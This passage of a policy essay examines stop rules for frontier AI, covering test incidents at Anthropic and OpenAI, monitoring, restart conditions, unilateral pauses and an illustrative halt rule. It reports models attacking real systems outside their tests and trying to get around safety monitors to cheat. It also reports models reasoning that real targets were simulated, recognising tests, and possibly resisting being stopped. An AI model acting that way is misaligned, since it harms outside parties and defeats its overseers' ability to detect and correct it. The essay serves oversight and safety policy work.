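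Anthropic halted more work after OpenAI's July disclosure led it to search its own records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and later found a fourth from January. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

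Oversight and robustness had both been weak. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run. Its audits before release had not indicated that its models might behave this badly. In one incident, the model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

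The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Tests resumed once the company had improved isolation, added a monitor that could block an action before it happened, and adopted safety practices for outside testers. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some exercises were still awaiting human review.

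### Models that get around their monitors

The new safeguards at both companies rely heavily on automated monitors, which a model may be able to disable or mislead. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises where cheating was possible, and in simulations that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. None of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the experiment's cybersecurity simulations.

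If an agent disabled its monitoring in real use, that would be a common-cause failure, because the agent's disregard for its limits would be a robustness fault and would also disable part of the oversight meant to catch it. OpenAI's half-hour rule, for example, starts only when a monitor raises an alert. The failure would become a full joint failure if no other working monitor could stop the agent in time.

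A model can also evade a monitor without tampering with it. When Anthropic tested a newer monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the real internet as a simulation. A separate system that blocked dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught this sort of behaviour. This is a good reason to keep some monitoring that does not depend on the model's explanation of its actions.

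### Which halts answered a joint failure?

| Halt | Joint failure? | Rule set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 19 days | Not shown | No |
| GPT-5.6's wider release, 13 days | Not shown | No |
| Hugging Face's removal of OpenAI's agents | Yes, at OpenAI | No AI rule; ordinary network security |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Yes, exposed by the intrusion | No published rule |
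| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Model's capability was the trigger | Trigger yes, restart condition no |
| Anthropic's February rollback | No, staff caught the fault | No published rule |
| Anthropic's April freeze | Yes, in training | No published rule |
| Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents | Yes, in outside testing | No published rule |

The government intervened in the two cases where nobody has shown a joint failure. It may have had undisclosed evidence, but both interventions concerned who could use a model after release. The joint failures happened earlier, during training and testing, when the companies were mostly monitoring themselves. Clearing GPT-5.6 for public release could not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the agents involved were running inside OpenAI without the public version's safeguards.

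The companies stopped some work without an outside order. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's summer pauses followed unauthorised access to other companies' computers, so they could only prevent a repeat. Anthropic's earlier halts are better models for a stop rule because they came in response to signs that training or its supervision was going wrong.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

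These cases come from two of the best-known AI companies. In Perez's much broader set of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system about 80% of the time. For AI agents, the main thing missing was the technical means to stop them.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits that pattern only partly. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents on 27 June and could presumably have ended the test, but its staff did not think they needed to. More legal power or a better off switch would not have corrected that judgment.

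The two language models classified the 1,213 incidents independently, using a method that Perez had fixed beforehand, which made it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results. Using two models catches some errors, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If each model misclassifies 10% of the incidents and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 12. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on at least 60, and in many of those cases their agreement could make a wrong classification look reliable.

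Incident reports may also omit that someone switched the system off. If they omitted a quarter of all stops, the true share of incidents with a stop would be about 27% rather than 20%. The main finding would still hold with an error of that size. The finding about what was missing is less certain, because it requires a model to judge from a short account whether a stop would have been possible and what prevented it. People who knew the systems could judge this better, at least for a random sample.

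Collections of incidents also miss many successful stops, because when a developer halts a model before it does harm, there may be no incident to record. Anthropic's February rollback, for example, was not public for six months. The share of dangerous AI systems stopped in time could therefore be higher than 20%, but a count of reported harms cannot show how much higher.

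## Which parts of these rules work for AI

The structure of stop rules for reactors and aircraft carries over to frontier AI better than the evidence behind them does. An AI company can set a trigger in advance, name the person who must act on it and publish the conditions for a restart. It is much harder to measure how close a model is to causing serious harm, or to be sure that every copy has stopped.

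### Triggers without a record of failures

The European formula for aircraft defects starts from a failure rate per flight hour, but AI developers have no such rate for the worst outcomes. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from safety engineering to an imaginary but typical AI company. They considered calculating the chance that the company would lose control of its own AI agents, but concluded that every stage of the calculation failed. There is no established way to divide the path to such a loss of control into steps, it has never happened, and tests of how readily models misbehave are too immature to supply the missing figures.

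Tests that find no serious failures give only partial assurance. If testers run a model 3,000 times without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. But if the model handles a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Engineers can assume this of a valve, because a valve can't detect whether it is in a test or an emergency. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models, gives reason to doubt it for AI. It reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96% of cases. If testers get 1,000 runs without a failure from such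 a model but trust only the 40 in which it showed no suspicion, the highest failure rate consistent with the results rises from 0.3% to about 7%. Ignoring the other 960 runs is too strict, because a model may suspect a test and still behave normally, but nobody knows how far to discount them.

Bad test results keep more of their value as evidence than good ones do. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence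 even when a model's written reasoning refers to a simulation. By the same logic, a stop rule can let a bad test result trigger a halt without letting a good one cancel it.

Nuclear regulators find it easier to measure equipment than oversight. For AI, oversight may be easier to measure, because software does much of the overseeing and people can test it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to intervene after an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the security rules have piled up. A company could set a threshold for any of these.

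Carlucci and colleagues also describe how such protections can weaken together without anything breaking. The same policies set an agent's permissions, the level at which monitors raise an alert, and the amount of human review. Staff under pressure to work faster may loosen all of these a little at a time, which would be a common-cause failure even if each change were sensible by itself. Protections can also become outdated overnight, when a company upgrades its model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. They worked from public documents and did not observe either problem at a real company, but the second suggests a trigger that is easy to apply. Any major upgrade should require new tests of the monitors before the model gets its predecessor's permissions.

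Regular testing matters more because monitoring is getting harder. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected. A fall in reported incidents would therefore not be reassuring by itself.

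### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

When evidence is this weak, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. There is a good case for putting it on the developer, as reactor licensing does. The developer knows the model best, runs most of the tests and profits from the release. If missing evidence counted in its favour, the developer would have a reason not to test for failures.

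AI companies often compare the dangers of AI with those of nuclear technology, but Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that these companies have discarded the limits on acceptable risk that came out of the nuclear age. The companies have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and changed their meaning. A developer that chooses its own standard can prove that it meets that standard without showing that anyone else should accept the risk.

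Their model for doing better is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of one for every 100 million.

Starr's design target might set a demanding public standard for AI. If a catastrophe caused by a model would kill a million people in a country of 300 million, the target of no more than three deaths a year on average would allow it at most three times in a million years. His upper limit of 30,000 deaths a year would allow one such catastrophe about every 33 years, which few people would accept. An average does not distinguish a million deaths at once from a million spread over centuries, but Starr recognised that societies also judge the chance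 of a single event with many victims.

No developer could show today that its model meets the stricter figure, so requiring such proof would in effect ban any model that might plausibly cause a catastrophe. Some people would welcome that, but others would object to giving up a useful technology just because nobody can measure a tiny probability. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military uses and regard talk of "existential" risk as speculative, so they might also reject the million deaths in the example.

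Their criticism is a reason not to let developers choose the standard, but it doesn't weaken the case for making them meet one. The standard could be modeled on the Swiss shutdown criteria, which test a reactor against an earthquake or flood of a stated severity. A public body could require AI developers to show that a model stays inside a specified test environment and that monitors catch a specified share of violations, both of which outsiders can check.

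The comparison with nuclear power has other critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics usually object that AI has many ordinary uses, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops quickly in directions that experts disagree about. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Stop rules support this argument. Swiss law can rely on a reactor staying where inspectors last saw it, but a rule for AI can't assume that a file will stay in place.

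### Who could order a halt

A regulator needs people who understand the system, access to it, and the legal power to stop it. The NRC has all three. For AI, they are split among different bodies.

| Body | Expertise | Access | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Inspectors based at plants, and specialists elsewhere | Plant, staff and records | Can order a shutdown |
| European Commission | Its AI Office, advised by a panel of independent scientists | Can demand access to a model | Can require withdrawal, backed by fines |
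| UK AISI | Researchers who test models before release | Depends on developers' cooperation | None |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The law requires no AI expertise | Receives incident reports | None |
| Independent evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes | Specialists | The same as employees | None, but they may publish |

The European Commission comes closest to the NRC, although its scientists can only alert the Commission, which then decides whether to demand access to a company's model. Perez notes that in the United States, the June executive order divides AI security work among five senior officials without naming one to lead.

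People can also easily underestimate how much work an inspection takes. The NRC spent 23,000 hours inspecting Fort Calhoun, which would take one person about 13 years. An AI regulator would need to examine a model and its developer in weeks, because a newer model might replace the first within months. The regulator would therefore have to keep a trained team ready rather than hire one after an incident.

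Inside the companies, closing the gap may be a matter of naming someone who can pause or restrict a model. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks and other documents that leading developers have published. They found an executive with the authority to let staff use a model before its audit was complete, but nobody named as having the authority to pause or restrict it afterwards. Such a person may well exist without appearing in public documents, but employees need to know whom to contact with an urgent concern at any hour.

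Perez describes a rule from the oil industry that would suit AI companies. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. People who see a danger often lack the authority to act on it, and this rule gives them a way to reach someone who has that authority. California and Connecticut now protect safety staff at AI developers who report a serious danger, but reporting a danger does not by itself shut a system down.

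Customers are another source of evidence. A bank or hospital may notice that an AI system is misbehaving before its developer does, but it can't inspect the model as an airline's engineers can inspect an aircraft. European law requires the customer to tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez proposes that the customer tell both at once, and that the authority be required to give a reasoned decision within a fixed time when a customer offers credible evidence that a halt is needed. This seems an easy improvement, because it uses information that already exists and gives the developer no chance to settle the matter privately first.

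### Six places to stop an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary computer program that acts on the model's output. For example, the model writes a request to send an email, and the program sends it. The two often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, and stopping it at one of them may leave part of it running.

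| Where | What a halt there does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Ends new instructions | Instructions it has already issued | Model's developer |
| Connections to tools and other services | Cuts off one way of acting | The program may try another route | Company using the agent |
| The program's server | Stops the program | Someone or something may start it again elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
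| The model's servers | Ends all answers from the model | The program, and tasks it has already started | Model's developer |
| The computer chips | Denies the model the hardware it runs on | Export controls restrict who buys chips, not what chips already sold are doing | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Switches off local equipment | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also destroy records | Utility or data centre |

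No law that Perez surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once. A regulator may therefore have the authority to order a halt while private companies control all the switches. Perez proposes requiring each of those companies to maintain its switch and use it on a public authority's order.

Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. When the Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An AI agent might do its damage before such a group could start coordinating.

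Some researchers would build the control into the chips. A chip would need periodic permission from its manufacturer or a regulator, and would stop working without it. The machine would therefore stop unless someone decided it could continue, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Whoever grants the permission would have to make that decision, and would need the same evidence as anyone deciding on a halt.

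A stop command also needs protection against impostors. In one test that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control of its system because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A capable model may resist being stopped, so the controls should not depend on its cooperation.

### Copied models, internal use and lasting effects

Grounding an aircraft type works partly because airliners are few, registered and hard to hide. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. A developer that withdraws a model can close its own service, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied or a company has published for download.

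For models of this kind, refusing permission beforehand matters much more than being able to halt them later. Security during training also matters much more, because a theft at that stage makes every later rule ineffective. A regulator could still order cloud providers to stop running a stolen copy if it could find out which customers had one.

A developer can also withdraw a model from the public and keep using it internally. Agents may be writing code, running experiments and helping to test the next model. Carlucci and colleagues focus on this internal use because such agents may be able to change the company's own software, including the software that monitors them. Over several months, people could come to judge new AI-written work against earlier AI-written tests and documents. A stop rule that covers only public release would not stop any of this. Internal use may deserve stricter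 limits than public release, since outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem there.

A halt also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. It may have sent messages, placed orders or changed a customer's records. It may also have started other programs that keep running after it stops, or hold a temporary password that still works after staff have changed its permissions. Stopping it halfway through a job can do damage too. If an agent is moving a hospital's records by deleting each one and then writing it elsewhere, an abrupt halt could lose any record it had deleted but not yet written.

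To avoid this, staff would normally stop the agent from starting anything new, let harmless half-finished work complete or reverse it, cancel whatever is waiting, and only then switch off the servers. If the agent is attacking someone, they should cut its connections at once and accept the loss of records. The safe state is reached when nothing the agent started is still acting and investigators have the logs. European law doesn't define the safe state, so a company would have to work out this sequence in advance.

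### What could justify a restart

After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and had to set its own condition for restarting them. It promised to make three changes first. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how staff design tests and their environments. By 1 October, the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

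Publishing the conditions first was good practice, because outsiders could compare the promise with the result. But the conditions were a list of tasks, and an organisation can complete a task such as installing a monitor without knowing whether the monitor would catch the next attack. AISI also judged its own readiness, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

In one respect, it is possible to get better proof that a repair works for AI than for a reactor. A developer can copy a repaired model and replay an incident as often as it likes, whereas nobody can keep repeating a reactor accident. The developer can also plant violations by instructing an agent to sabotage code, then count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught 198 out of 200, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 3% of violations of that kind.

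Testing with planted violations has two weaknesses. Staff choose the violations, so the result may not apply to one that nobody imagined, and the model may recognise a replay as a test. Outside evaluators should therefore choose some of the violations and keep them secret from the developer.

It is harder to say how long an AI company should have to demonstrate better management. Reactor owners had to do so over months or years, but the reactor stayed the same. An AI company may replace its model twice in that time, and each replacement would make the evidence about its monitors out of date. A sensible restart condition would require the company to repeat the technical tests for every new model. Separately, evaluators would follow the organisation for a fixed period, such as a year, to check whether staff acted on alerts and met their own deadlines.

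A model can also return to service in stages, as a reactor does. The developer could restore it first without internet access, then with access to a few approved services, and extend its permissions only after staff had reviewed what it did at each stage.

### Pausing while competitors continue

All of this assumes that a company makes the world safer by stopping, and some people in the industry doubt it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued against a company promising to pause alone. Before joining Anthropic, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, but was less sure that a partial one would help. If the most careful developer stops, its competitors carry on and take its customers, and it loses its influence and its chance to study the most capable models.

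Whether one company's pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and each of its three rivals adds 2, for a total of 7. If the company pauses and the rivals don't react, the total falls to 6. If the rivals hurry because it has paused, and each adds 2.5 points, the total rises to 7.5. In this example, the pause increases the total risk if each rival's contribution grows by more than a sixth. Nobody has measured how rivals respond, so people who agree about the danger can disagree about the pause.

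The argument is much weaker for a company in joint failure. If the company contributes 5 points of the danger because its model and its monitoring are both in poor shape, a pause cuts the total from 11 to 6. Each rival would have to become more than 80% more dangerous to cancel that out. Karnofsky's case also rests on the company being more careful than those that would overtake it, and a company that can't tell what its models are doing can no longer claim to be. The length of the pause matters too, because a company could lose its position by promising to stop indefinitely, but probably would not by halting for a few weeks to repair its monitoring.

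Every developer can also use this argument by believing that its rivals are less careful, and if they all do, nobody stops. In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause unilaterally. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so signing does not mean that they all want a pause.

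The obvious solution is for companies to slow down together. In July, nearly 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international ability to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies agree not to exceed certain capability levels until they met stated conditions. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Later that month, the US president and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

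Such a plan is easier to endorse than to carry out. Companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and each would want to know that the others were complying. Anthropic has therefore asked for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". Governments face a similar problem. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A pause that froze the current ranking of AI companies or countries could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

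Britain is trying a less ambitious agreement. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could help even without an agreed pause. For example, they could give Anthropic the evidence about competitors that it needs to keep its promise to match their safeguards.

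Another view is that resilience is easier to achieve than any pause, because most of the measures don't need a rival's consent. Perez suggests several. A bank could hold a large transfer for a few hours before making it final. Companies could keep deleted files recoverable and store copies of essential records where no AI agent can reach them. Hospitals and water companies could maintain a minimum service without AI, and agent-controlled equipment could have a manual stop that anyone present can use.

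These resilience measures suit harm that people can contain or reverse, and would do little about an AI agent that helped someone build a biological weapon. They are therefore better treated as preparation for a halt than as a replacement for one. A regulator has less reason to hesitate over halting a hospital's AI system if the hospital can manage for a week without it.

### An illustrative rule for an AI company

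The most useful limit for a joint rule comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who propose that overseers should be able to detect and interrupt any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can carry it out. If they can't, the company should slow the system down or hold back its output until they can. If the system has already caused losses by acting faster than its overseers could respond, the company should halt it, audit what it did, repair the harm and change the design before restarting.

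The rule below builds on that limit. No company or regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company tests every new model before staff use it, and again each month. One test checks whether the model stays within its permitted environment. Another checks whether monitors catch planted violations. |
| Threshold | Robustness fails if the model tries to leave its environment in more than 0.5% of runs. Oversight fails if monitors miss more than 5% of violations, or if intervening takes longer than the model's fastest dangerous action. A missing result counts as a failure. |
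| Decision-maker | Outside evaluators confirm the results. A named duty officer must then act, without discretion. |
| Action | After one failure, the company slows the model, holds its riskier actions for review and reduces its access. After both, or after any real break-in, it halts all use, including internal use. |
| Restart condition | The company explains the cause, audits the model's past actions and passes both tests again, with some violations chosen by the evaluators. The regulator approves a return in stages. |

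The regulator's approval would require a law that neither the United States nor the European Union has, so a company adopting the rule today would have to give the evaluators the power to approve by contract.

K is an invented model that its developer uses to write and run software. In 2,000 test runs, K tries to leave its permitted environment 14 times, or 0.7%. Monitors miss 12 of 200 planted violations, or 6%. K's fastest dangerous action, copying a password and using it on another system, takes 4 minutes. The monitors take 3 minutes to raise an alert, and staff take another 25 to respond.

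K fails on robustness, and its developer fails on oversight in two ways. The developer could fix the timing within a day by delaying each use of a password by half an hour, but its monitors would still miss too many violations. Under the rule, the duty officer has to halt K.

The company could reasonably object that 14 attempts might be bad luck. Whether that objection holds depends on who has to prove what, as the table shows for 2,000 runs and a limit of 0.5%.

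| Standard | Attempts at which K fails | Result for K, with 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit | 5 or more | Fails |
| The measured rate decides | 11 or more | Fails |
| Regulator must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above the limit | 16 or more | Passes |

The same test result halts K under the first two standards and clears it under the third. The rule above uses the measured rate, which is simple but gives small tests as much weight as large ones. Requiring proof from the developer is safer and would give the developer a reason to run more tests.

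The company might also argue that K did not believe the tests were real. Suppose K wrote in 1,600 of the runs that it might be in a test, and made 8 of its 14 attempts in those runs, a rate of 0.5%. The other 400 runs contain 6 attempts, a rate of 1.5%. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that K would behave better in real use.

A harder dispute is over what the thresholds mean outside the laboratory. Suppose K does 50,000 tasks a day and 1 in 1,000 gives it the kind of opportunity the tests did. At its measured rates, K would make about 128 attempts a year to leave its environment, and monitors would miss about 8. A model exactly at both limits would make about 91 attempts, of which monitors would miss between 4 and 5. The rule would therefore halt K but allow a model only moderately safer. Whether five missed attempts a year is acceptable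 depends on what a missed attempt could lead to. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess, and could easily be ten times too high or too low. Khlaaf and West would add that the company should not choose the limit.

People could also disagree about whether K's two failures are separate. If the same manager had relaxed K's restrictions and cut back the monitoring to meet a deadline, the company might say it had made one mistake and should face one penalty. But separate tests found both protections too weak, so counting both failures doesn't count the same evidence twice. The shared cause is a further reason to halt, because that manager may have relaxed other protections that nobody has tested.

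Finally, suppose a rival is six weeks from releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards. Someone persuaded by Karnofsky's argument might want an exception that lets K keep running. The rule has no such exception, and critics could fairly say it leaves out a real danger. The case for refusing the exception is that K's developer has just failed to show that its own safeguards work, and the pause to fix the monitors might last less than six weeks.
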